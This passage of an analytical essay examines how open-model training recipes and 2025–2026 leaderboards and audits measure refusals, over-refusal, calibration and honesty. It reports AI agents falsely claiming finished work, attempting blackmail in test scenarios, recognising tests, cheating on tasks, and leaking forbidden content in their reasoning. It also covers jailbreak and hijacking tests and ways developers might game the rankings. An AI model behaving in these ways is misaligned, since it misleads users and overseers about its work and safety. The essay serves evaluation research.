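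Despite these losses, a developer doesn't have to give up safety to win comparisons. About 111,000 of the 939,000 requests in Tülu 3's instruction data came from safety collections. When the team left them out, the smallest model's safety average was 74.7% instead of 93.1%, but its AlpacaEval win rate stayed at 12.4%. Bianchi and colleagues had found the same with far less data in 2023. The Tülu 3 team also found that harmless requests resembling ones a model should decline helped prevent over-refusal.

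### Olmo 3 and preference tuning for reasoning

In 2025 the Allen Institute used preference tuning to improve reasoning. Earlier projects had used it mainly to bring models closer to human values and preferences, according to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). For each request, the preferred answer came from Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from the version with 0.6 billion. The institute assigned these labels without comparing the two answers, much as Intel had done when it built the pairs for neural-chat in 2023.

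Training on the contrast between good and bad answers worked better than training on the good answers alone. Further instruction tuning on the large model's answers lowered a development version's average from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on pairs of good and bad answers raised it to 72.9. But when the request is harmful, DPO trains the model on whatever difference exists between the answers of two sizes of Qwen, and the larger model's answer isn't necessarily the better refusal. About 6% of the 200,000 requests came from safety collections.

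Reinforcement learning followed, with about 105,000 requests for Olmo 3 Think, the version that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Programs checked the maths, ran the code against test cases and tested whether answers followed instructions about form. General chat made up a fifth of the requests, and there was no safety category. Another copy of Qwen 3 graded each chat answer between 0 and 1. The researchers had reason to keep this judge, because when they trained on IFEval's instructions alone, the AlpacaEval score fell as the IFEval score rose.

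Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly, is the clearest evidence that developers were no longer tuning mainly for win rate. Reinforcement learning cut its AlpacaEval win rate from 69.7% to 59.8% but raised its score on AIME 2025, a maths competition, from 23.3% to 57.9%. A team tuning for win rate would have stopped before this stage. Ettinger and colleagues had also adjusted the preference data to favour shorter answers, because they had noticed that the usual ways of producing such data encourage wordiness.

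The safety results are harder to explain. Olmo 3.1 Think is the same 32-billion-parameter model trained for about three times as many reinforcement learning steps. Its safety average rose from 68.8% to 83.6%, although none of the added training was about safety. The researchers' summary mentions the five-point drop on AlpacaEval but not this much larger gain. The average doesn't distinguish between resisting more jailbreaks and declining fewer harmless requests.

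The two versions also started at very different levels of safety, with Think scoring 64.8% after instruction tuning and Instruct 92.1%. Both had been trained on requests from the same three safety collections. For Think, DeepSeek's R1 model had written the reasoning and replies. A model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output scored 63.6% on the same tests, so learning from R1 may explain Think's lower score.

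The next table shows which tests each team chose for its main set:

| Kind of test | Tülu 3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, with a judge | AlpacaEval 2, HREF (unseen) | AlpacaEval 2 |
| Programming | HumanEval, HumanEval+, BigCodeBench (unseen) | HumanEval+, MBPP+, LiveCodeBench |
| Use of tools | None | Function calls, questions about scientific papers, factual questions with web search (Instruct only) |
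| Refusals | Six tests, two of which include harmless requests | A safety average |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | None |
| Calibration | None | None |

Since Zephyr, these recipes have clearly come to include refusals but not honesty, and the one test of truthfulness disappeared between the two projects. Moon found that overconfidence rose after preference tuning in both recipes, and neither team's tests would have revealed it.

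One of the three safety collections, CoCoNot, includes requests that no model can answer properly, because they leave out information or have no determinate answer. But the teams' tests give no credit for recognising such requests. On PopQA, a test of facts about obscure subjects, the smaller Instruct model's score fell from 20.7% to 14.1% during reinforcement learning. The score counts only correct answers, so the drop doesn't show whether the model made more mistakes or admitted ignorance more often.

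### Chinese models and models tuned only for reasoning

Ettinger and colleagues also ran their tests on other open models, including several from Alibaba and DeepSeek. These results describe how the models behave and not what their developers were aiming for:

| Model | MATH | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B, with reasoning | 95.4 | 75.6 | 69.0 |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B, with reasoning | 96.7 | 80.9 | 82.7 |
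| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 92.6 | 26.2 | 63.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 7B | 87.9 | 7.7 | 54.0 |
| OpenThinker3 7B | 94.5 | 24.0 | 31.6 |
| OpenReasoning Nemotron 7B | 94.6 | 8.6 | 30.3 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 95.1 | 52.1 | 70.7 |

Alibaba's models do well on both maths and judged chat, so checkable tasks have not replaced judges' ratings as the target everywhere. Without written reasoning, Qwen 3 VL reached 84.3% on AlpacaEval 2, the highest of the models its size that the team tested. The newer Qwen model with reasoning scored almost 14 points higher on safety than the older one.

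DeepSeek's two distilled models, smaller models trained on R1's answers, are good at maths but poor at winning chat comparisons. The same is true of OpenThinker3, whose developers used only instruction tuning on reasoning problems and no preference data. OpenThinker3 also has one of the two lowest safety scores in the table. With a win rate of 24%, it was clearly not tuned to please voters, so developers who focus on checkable tasks can evidently neglect refusals just as badly as those who focus on votes.

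Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models on their work as agents, partly by how often they need correcting. When Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October 2026, Arena added it to the coding ranking on the 23rd and the agent ranking the next day, but Arena's changelog showed no text ranking entry for it by the 26th. A developer can now get publicity from a ranking in which an agreeable tone probably matters less than in the text ranking.

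### RewardBench and its successor

Reward models have had their own ranking, RewardBench, since 2024, and it included refusals from the start. It gives a reward model a request with two answers, one of which its creators consider better. The model gets the point if it scores that answer higher, so guessing earns 50%. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) lists its four parts as ordinary chat, difficult chat, reasoning and safety, with 2,985 requests in total. The safety part includes both requests a model should decline and requests it should answer. For instance, a reward model should prefer a refusal when someone asks how to poison a neighbour, and an answer when a gardener asks which plants are poisonous.

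A developer who picked a reward model from this table was therefore choosing partly by how well it judged refusals, which AlpacaEval and Arena did not score separately. But *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among the best reward models, a higher RewardBench score went with worse results in the language models trained with them. The paper introduced a rival test, but Lambert and colleagues also warned that strong results on such tests don't necessarily carry over to reinforcement learning.

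*Skywork-Reward* (2024) presented 80,000 preference pairs and two reward models that reached the top of RewardBench. The developers then removed the benchmark's test prompts that had leaked into the data and released a cleaned version. Scores improved in most categories afterward, so the leaked prompts probably had little to do with the models' success.

RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, followed in 2025. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) describes it as having 1,865 cases in six groups, including safety and factuality. Most cases contain one good answer and three bad ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. The factuality group gives developers a reason to care whether a reward model detects false statements, but it doesn't test honesty or calibration.

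*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that its scores are a good guide for choosing the best of several finished answers. For reinforcement learning, it calls a high score necessary but not sufficient, and advises developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model instead of using the model itself. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) gives another reason to look at several tests, because one of its reward models, with 1.7 billion parameters, beat a model with 70 billion on every benchmark except the two RewardBenches.

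### What developers write about their models

The Allen Institute's reports run to dozens of pages, which is unusual. *Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, AIES 2025) examined 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face as of June 2024. It used a program to check which parts of each model's description the developer had filled in, ignoring placeholder text. About 15.9% of the descriptions reported some evaluation of the model's performance, and only 2.2% mentioned risks or limitations.

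Among 7,092 models with public training data and other details, those with a reported evaluation had about 2.5 times the odds of also having documented risks. This held after the researchers adjusted for team size, model size, popularity and other features. Evaluation itself therefore doesn't seem to crowd out concern about risks.

By contrast, models with higher scores were less likely to document risks. Among 789 of these models that had entered the first Open LLM Leaderboard, 8.7% documented risks. An average score one standard deviation higher was associated with 53% lower odds of doing so, equivalent to a chance of about 4% instead of 8.7%.

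This is some of the most direct evidence that competition and neglect went together, but it has limits. The study measures what developers wrote, not how their models behave, so a model with an empty page may still refuse harmful requests properly. Only about 70 of the 789 models had any risks documented. The study also did not control for merging, and someone who merges models in an afternoon may both score well and write little.

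### Small teams, missing data and outside filters

The same study supports a simpler explanation, which is that hobbyists working alone may skip documenting risks whether or not there is a leaderboard. Individuals had contributed almost 88% of the usable models, and most of these had received no outside contributions. Larger teams were more likely to document risks. Hugging Face had found in an earlier survey that people considered the section on risks the longest and hardest part of a model's description. Lack of staff can't be the whole explanation, though, because companies on the leaderboard were less likely to document risks than other developers of comparable models.

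Testing also costs money. Ettinger and colleagues spent between 10% and 20% of their computing budget on evaluation while developing the recipe for the smaller Olmo 3 models. A team with less money has to choose which tests to run, and it will probably keep the ones readers expect to see, which would add to the influence of leaderboards.

Developers could more easily blame a lack of training data in 2023 than they can now. Since Tülu 3, anyone can download a large set of safety examples, and adding them to instruction tuning doesn't visibly lower win rate. Good examples are still scarce for newer kinds of model, as Olmo 3 Think's low starting score suggests. Developers have less of an excuse for poor calibration, because Xiao and colleagues greatly improved it with 3,000 multiple-choice questions.

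Some developers may also leave refusals to a separate filter. A company that runs its own chatbot can screen requests and answers with a second model, such as WildGuard, the classifier that graded Tülu 3's refusals. This may protect its customers well even if the chat model rarely declines anything. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the chat model and can choose whether to add a filter. The safety scores above describe the chat model alone, so they may understate how safe a company's own service is. But a filter like this can't correct a confident mistake about a harmless question, so it doesn't explain why these developers didn't test calibration.

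## 2025 to 2026: leaderboards begin to score refusals and deception

The chat rankings in which the Allen Institute competed did not score refusals separately, so its tests of its models' refusals were voluntary. Between November 2025 and December 2026, Arena and the testing company Artificial Analysis introduced four public scores for some qualities that the older rankings left out. A model can lose points on these scores for guessing wrongly, misreporting its own work or helping with a crime.

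### HELM Safety and Libra-Leaderboard

Researchers had tried something similar in late 2024, with much less publicity. Stanford's HELM Safety collected several existing tests in one public table, including XSTest, which uses harmless questions to catch over-refusal. It also uses HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests on topics such as cybercrime, misinformation and chemical weapons. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* explains that HELM sends the requests in plain form and has a classifier judge the answers, whereas the original benchmark combined them with 16 attack methods. A model can do well on plain requests by declining whatever sounds openly criminal. The lab has results for 81 models and lists the test as saturated, meaning that too many models do well for it to tell them apart.

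An academic team released Libra-Leaderboard in December 2024 with 26 models. It combined safety and capability in a single rank. A plain average would let a very capable model make up for poor safety, so Libra measures how far a model is from a perfect result on both:

$$d=\sqrt{(1-S)^2+(1-C)^2}$$

Here S is the safety score and C the capability score, each between 0 and 1, and the model with the smallest distance d ranks first. Suppose model A scores 0.9 for capability and 0.5 for safety, while model B scores 0.7 for both. Both average 0.7, but A's distance is 0.51 and B's is 0.42, so B ranks higher. If A's developer raises its capability score by 0.1, the distance falls only to 0.50. The same gain in safety would reduce it to 0.41 and put A just ahead of B. A developer therefore gains more in this ranking by improving whichever score is lower.

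### AA-Omniscience and wrong guesses

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, tests models on factual questions and gives one point for a correct answer, nothing for an abstention and minus one for a wrong answer. Scores range from −100 to 100. Kalai and colleagues had argued for such a penalty. With a one-point penalty, answering raises a model's expected score only if the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

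In the earlier example, one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest, while a second guesses on those 40 and gets eight of them right. On AA-Omniscience, the first model scores 60 and the second scores 36. Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly. It is 0% for the first model and 100% for the second. A model that never answered would also have a rate of 0%, so readers need both the score and the hallucination rate.

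At launch, only three models scored above zero, all of them closed. Every open-weight model in the ranking therefore gave at least as many wrong answers as correct ones. An open developer could now rise in a public ranking by teaching a model to admit ignorance, which none of the six tests on Hugging Face's second leaderboard had rewarded. But a model gains nothing for saying it is 60% sure instead of certain, so the score measures abstention better than calibration.

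### How Arena scores agents

An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching the web, running commands and writing files. Arena opened a ranking for this kind of work in June 2026. It recorded 128,244 sessions in one week, and about three quarters of them used at least one tool.

Visitors don't vote between two agents here. Arena (2026) describes a method closer to a medical trial, in which chance decides which model handles a session. For each signal, such as the share of tasks that visitors approve, a model's score is its distance from the average model:

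$$\tau_j=\bar Y_j-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bar Y_k$$

Here Ȳ_j is the average result in the sessions of model j, and K is the number of models. If visitors approve 70%, 60% and 50% of the tasks that three models complete, the scores are +10, 0 and −10 points. Random assignment keeps a model from looking good merely because its users bring easy tasks. Recent sessions count for more, and the headline score is the average over the signals. In June there were five:

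| Signal | Result that counts in the model's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The visitor marks the task as a success |
| Praise vs. complaint | The visitor's messages contain more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | The model fixes a mistake after the visitor corrects it |
| Bash recovery | After a failed command, the model soon writes one that works |
| Tool hallucination | The model doesn't call a tool that doesn't exist |

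Like the chat votes, the agent ranking's five signals could all be favorable even when the model lied. For example, a visitor might ask for a sales report, read that the agent had checked every figure, and approve the task with thanks, although the agent never opened the spreadsheet. Arena had noticed agents presenting incomplete work as complete, which it called "bluffing", but the first score did not penalize it.

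Arena's Alignment Index, built from real users' agent sessions and launched on 8 October 2026, does penalise such behaviour. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), the index checks whether a model did something the user didn't ask for, attributed a statement or a fact to the wrong source, or falsely claimed to have finished a task. In the first version, several OpenAI models ranked near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth, and Claude Fable was ninth.

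The index comes closer to measuring honesty than TruthfulQA did, because a session's log records what the agent saw. If a program's tests fail and the agent writes that they all passed, it has contradicted its own evidence. But an agent that misreads a long error message and reports success has made a mistake, though the user sees the same false statement. False attributions are ambiguous in the same way, since a model may invent a source or confuse two articles. Only some of the failures the index counts are therefore lies, but a high rank still means that an agent's reports are reliable, which is what most users want to know.

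### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis published its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) lists the index's five component tests. Four are versions of public tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound harmful. The company wrote the fifth to test whether a model's refusals hold up against common workarounds.

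The score is a weighted mean of the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and the share of harmless requests that it answers. Both kinds of request concern the same types of harm. Refusals of harmful requests count for more because the company considers the harms in the index especially serious. It tests closed models through their developers' services. It runs open-weight models itself, without a separate safety filter, since a determined person could do the same.

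A real case shows how much this choice can matter. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Moonshot's open-weight model twice on the questions from XSTest. One set-up ran the published weights without a filter, and the other used Moonshot's own service, whose filter often returned an empty reply. The last column of this table applies an ordinary weighted average in which refusals count for two thirds. That weight is only an illustration:

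| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, weights without a filter | 86.5% | 96% | 89.7 |
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's service | 98% | 30% | 75.3 |
| Invented model that refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 |
| Invented model that answers half the harmful requests and all harmless ones | 50% | 100% | 66.7 |

The filter stopped more harmful requests but also most of the harmless ones. Only the first row applies to someone who downloads the weights. A customer of Moonshot's service would have encountered the over-refusal in the second row, which the filter causes rather than the model's training. Comparing an open model without a filter to a closed model with one therefore mixes the effects of training and filtering, although it does describe what each user can get.

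The last two rows show a limit of any simple weighted average. At this weight, a permissive model and one that refuses everything get the same score. A harmonic mean would give the model that refuses everything a zero. With either average, it is much harder to win by refusing everything when the test includes harmless requests than when it contains only harmful ones.

The index deliberately covers a narrow set of harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It excludes bias, manipulation and ideology because the right response to them is a matter of judgment. The accompanying list of risks also includes deception and sycophancy, but Artificial Analysis has left them for a later version, so flattering users does not currently lower a model's score.

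### Arena's agent safety ranking

Two days later Arena published a ranking of 15 open-weight models by how often they help with harmful tasks. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉*, reported that Arena had taken 735 requests from about 180,000 real conversations. The requests concerned cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy, and a model should decline all of them. Each model worked on every request five times, for a total of 3,675 runs per model, in a sandbox without internet access or real accounts. Another model then graded whether it had actually helped.

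On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax, complied in 44.2% of runs. The models helped with fraud more often (18.9%) than with cyberattacks (11.6%), perhaps because a fraudulent message can look much like ordinary advertising.

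Counting a request as answered if the model complied at least once in five runs raises the average from 15% to 28.8%, and MiniMax's rate from 44.2% to 68.3%. If MiniMax's model had a 44.2% chance of complying with every request in every run, its five-run rate would have been almost 95%. Its refusals therefore depended at least partly on the request. It never helped with nearly a third of the requests and must have helped with many others almost every time. The five-run figure is more useful for judging misuse, because a person who has downloaded a model can repeat a request as often as they like.

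Some models also acted before they refused. 凤凰网科技 gives a figure of 29.5% for this, but does not specify whether it is a share of all runs or only of refusals. Opening a folder before refusing does no harm, but an agent that refuses after sending the first fraudulent message has refused too late. A test that grades only the final reply would record a correct refusal in both cases.

Models that began by calling a tool complied in 26.9% of runs, compared with 2.1% for those that began with text. The opening text may often have been the refusal itself, which would help explain the lower rate, so the gap doesn't show that writing before acting makes a model safer. Testing that would mean requiring models to write first in half of the runs and comparing the results.

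Arena calls the ranking a preview. The test had no person to argue with the agents or rephrase a request, and closed models have not yet been tested. The 15% therefore isn't evidence that open models are worse than closed ones. Results among the open models differ by a factor of twelve between first and last place. All 15 developers published weights that anyone can change, so openness alone doesn't explain why some trained their models to refuse and others apparently did so much less.

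### Audits of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

An audit can examine one model more closely than a ranking, which gives every model the same few tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which was probably the most capable open-weight model when it appeared in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests with a plainly stated malicious purpose, even when the testers used the most effective of 30 publicly known methods for getting around refusals.

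The same model refused none of ten longer tasks that required developing attacks on software with known flaws. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive cyber tasks or its dual-use biology tasks, which have both harmless and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused the cyber tasks so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish that part of the test.

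These results are consistent, because CAISI's 30 requests stated a malicious purpose and the long tasks didn't. GLM-5.2 had evidently learned to recognise openly criminal wording, which most safety data for single requests would teach it. It is harder to decide whether it should have refused the long tasks, since security staff do similar work to find flaws before attackers do. GLM-5.2 would have scored well in a ranking based only on the 30 requests and come last in one based only on the long tasks.

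CAISI also found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks, which hide instructions in material such as an email, made GLM-5.2 carry out an attacker's task. The model appeared more resistant than the other open-weight models CAISI tested. For mathematics, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai that asks the model to state its confidence between 0% and 100% after each answer. This gave CAISI the data to calculate a calibration score from several hundred answers, but its assessment reports only how many were correct.

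Agarwal's audit of Kimi K3 covered honesty as well as refusals. He ran the MASK test, which compares what a model says under pressure with what it says when asked neutrally:

| | MASK honesty score | Attempted blackmail in a test scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, Moonshot's service, with reasoning | 0.94 | 4% |
| Kimi K3, weights without a filter or reasoning | 0.51 | 22% to 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 | 0% |
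| GPT-4o | 0.54 | 13% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 98% |

Depending on the set-up, Kimi K3 was either the most honest of the four models or about as honest as GPT-4o, which is more than two years old. Agarwal concludes that no single figure is stable enough to base policy on. His two set-ups differed in host, filter and reasoning, so the table can't show which of these made the model more honest. The change would be a real improvement if the model answered honestly after reasoning, but not if the filter only avoided lies by returning empty replies.

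Agarwal read all 100 runs of the blackmail scenario with reasoning and found that Kimi K3 had explicitly identified the situation as a test in every one. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real tasks, which is an argument for Arena's use of ordinary sessions. Agarwal worked alone, and an appendix to the audit gives different XSTest figures from the main text, so the refusal rates above need confirmation. If correct, the 4% rate of needless refusals would be far below Llama 2-Chat's 38% in 2023.

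In tests that the cloud company Ubicloud published in July 2026, three open-weight models gave visible answers that refused a request or kept to the task, but the reasoning they wrote beforehand contained the forbidden content or a secret they should have protected. Standard tests grade only the answer, so they count these responses as passes, even though anyone who runs the weights themselves can read the reasoning.

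### Whether capable or popular models refuse better

In the 2026 results, more capable models were neither consistently better nor consistently worse at refusing, which makes the new rankings harder to interpret. If they had always refused better, a safety score would mostly repeat the capability score, as Ren and colleagues had found for TruthfulQA, whereas a consistent decline would have forced developers to choose between capability and safety.

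Inkling 2 Small and Kimi K3.1 Pro, which come from different developers, had the two lowest rates of compliance with harmful requests in Arena's test, though they apparently differ in capability. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), a ranking of 69 models dated 22 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large model, was 24th, a good place for an open model. An earlier small Inkling model was 68th.

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* offers another comparison. It comes from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and pays the public to try to make them misbehave. In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of 24 models to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%. These two do fit the idea that more capable models refuse better, since Nemotron ranks 65th on the Coding Index and GPT-6.1 Terra ranks ninth.

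Capability explains much less about cheating. Gray Swan gives agents ordinary tasks that they can complete dishonestly and counts how often they do so. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. All three are among the 15 best models on the Coding Index, and Neon ranks slightly above Astra. A company choosing an agent from those 15 could therefore end up with one that cheats more than twenty times as often as another.

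Honesty under pressure doesn't seem to increase with capability either. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* reported that Kimi K3 came first among open models on Artificial Analysis's general ranking in July 2026. It also led Arena's web development ranking, but without a filter and reasoning, it did no better on MASK than GPT-4o. This fits the MASK researchers' earlier finding.

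The new tests suggest that refusals and honesty needn't conflict. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models on 904 scenarios covering honesty, safety, manipulation, scheming and other behaviour. A statistical analysis found that one general factor explained a substantial part of the differences between models, so a model that did well in one area tended to do well in others. This could mean that careful post-training improves many kinds of behaviour together. It could also reflect biases in the AI judge that scored all the scenarios, although the researchers checked its scores against human scores.

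Open models as a group probably trail closed ones on refusals. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models did worst in a comparison of how models behave as agents, and CAISI and Ubicloud also found American closed models ahead. Part of the gap comes from the filters that closed developers put around their models. There is even less evidence on how refusals relate to popularity, because none of these studies compares refusal scores with Arena's text votes across many open models. That comparison would show whether the voting penalty for refusals that Pasch measured still puts the more careful open models at a disadvantage.

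### Old problems in the new rankings

Contamination is a risk for the Safety Index because four of its five tests build on public ones. Training on similar requests would also raise the score, as training on similar problems did for GSM8K. Gray Swan keeps its test items private for this reason. Arena's agent safety test uses 735 requests that no existing collection contained. This protects the first results, but the requests will become less useful if developers learn what they are.

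Language models again do much of the judging. Deciding whether an agent helped with a fraud is easier than picking the nicer of two essays, because the grader can look for particular actions, though it can still miss them. Arena had this problem with the simple rules it used to find failed commands in its agent ranking. The rules marked correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed some real errors. On 12 October 2026, Arena replaced them with an LLM judge that considers the purpose and outcome of each command, according to its changelog.

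On the same day, Arena changed the signal from Bash recovery, which counted the steps a model needed after an error, to Bash Reliability, which counts failures per command. Under the old version, a model that made no errors got no credit. Steerability had changed on 30 September for a similar reason. Its old rule gave a model credit for fixing a mistake after a correction. Suppose model A needs ten corrections in 100 turns and acts on nine of them, while model B needs two and acts on one. The old rule gives A 90% and B 50%, though most users would rather work with B. The new rule evaluates every turn and penalises repeated corrections more heavily, so B scores higher.

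Both changes are improvements, and Arena published its reasons. But a reader who compares a model's place in September with its place in November can't tell how much of the difference comes from the model. By 22 November the Coding Index showed four signals instead of the original five and no longer included tool hallucination. Arena also noted that the newest leading models need fewer corrections, an advantage the old Steerability score had missed. The new score therefore helped the companies at the top, most of which sell closed models. They deserved the credit if their models made fewer mistakes, but an open developer could fairly ask to see the old and new scores side by side. Arena has promised to publish recalculated scores for the earlier period.

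The organizations that publish these scores may have conflicts of interest. Arena announced the Alignment Index on the day it reported a $200 million investment at a valuation of $3.1 billion. It presented itself as the neutral third party that the world needs, but it also sells evaluations to developers whose models it ranks. Artificial Analysis developed its list of risks with NVIDIA and Microsoft, and its other partners include Nous Research and NAVER. All four companies make models. The partners also identified the harms of most concern, and the first version of the index starts with those. There is no sign that any partner influenced a score, but they did have a say in what the score covers. A model maker has more reason to suggest weapons and child abuse, on which every respectable company agrees, than flattery, which may keep customers coming back. CAISI is an American agency comparing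 Chinese models with American ones, though it gave GLM-5.2 credit where its results were good.

The two December rankings are too recent to have shaped the models in them. Developers who now want to rank higher have some easy options. They could add a few thousand refusals on the Safety Index's subjects and leave everything else unchanged. The index's harmless requests would show whether a model had become too cautious about those subjects, but not whether it had begun to refuse ordinary medical questions. For AA-Omniscience, they could train a model to abstain on obscure topics without teaching it to judge its own confidence, which Moon found much harder. An agent that begins every task with a sentence of text would match the pattern of safe models in Arena's test even if the sentence made no difference.

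Some of this tuning would still do good, since a model that refuses to help with fraud protects the victim just as well if its developer's motive was a higher rank. But such tuning can fail, as GLM-5.2 shows, because a model may refuse a harmful request in one wording and then do similar work when it is phrased as a technical task. CAISI also points out that users who run open weights themselves can get around even robust refusals, so a good score for the published model may not apply to every copy in use.

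Private tests are one way to check what tuning has achieved. If open models start to score much better on the Safety Index but people break them just as often in Gray Swan's challenges, their developers will probably have tuned them to the index. If scores rise and people also break the models less often, the new rankings will have led developers to make models safer, which the chat votes did not.
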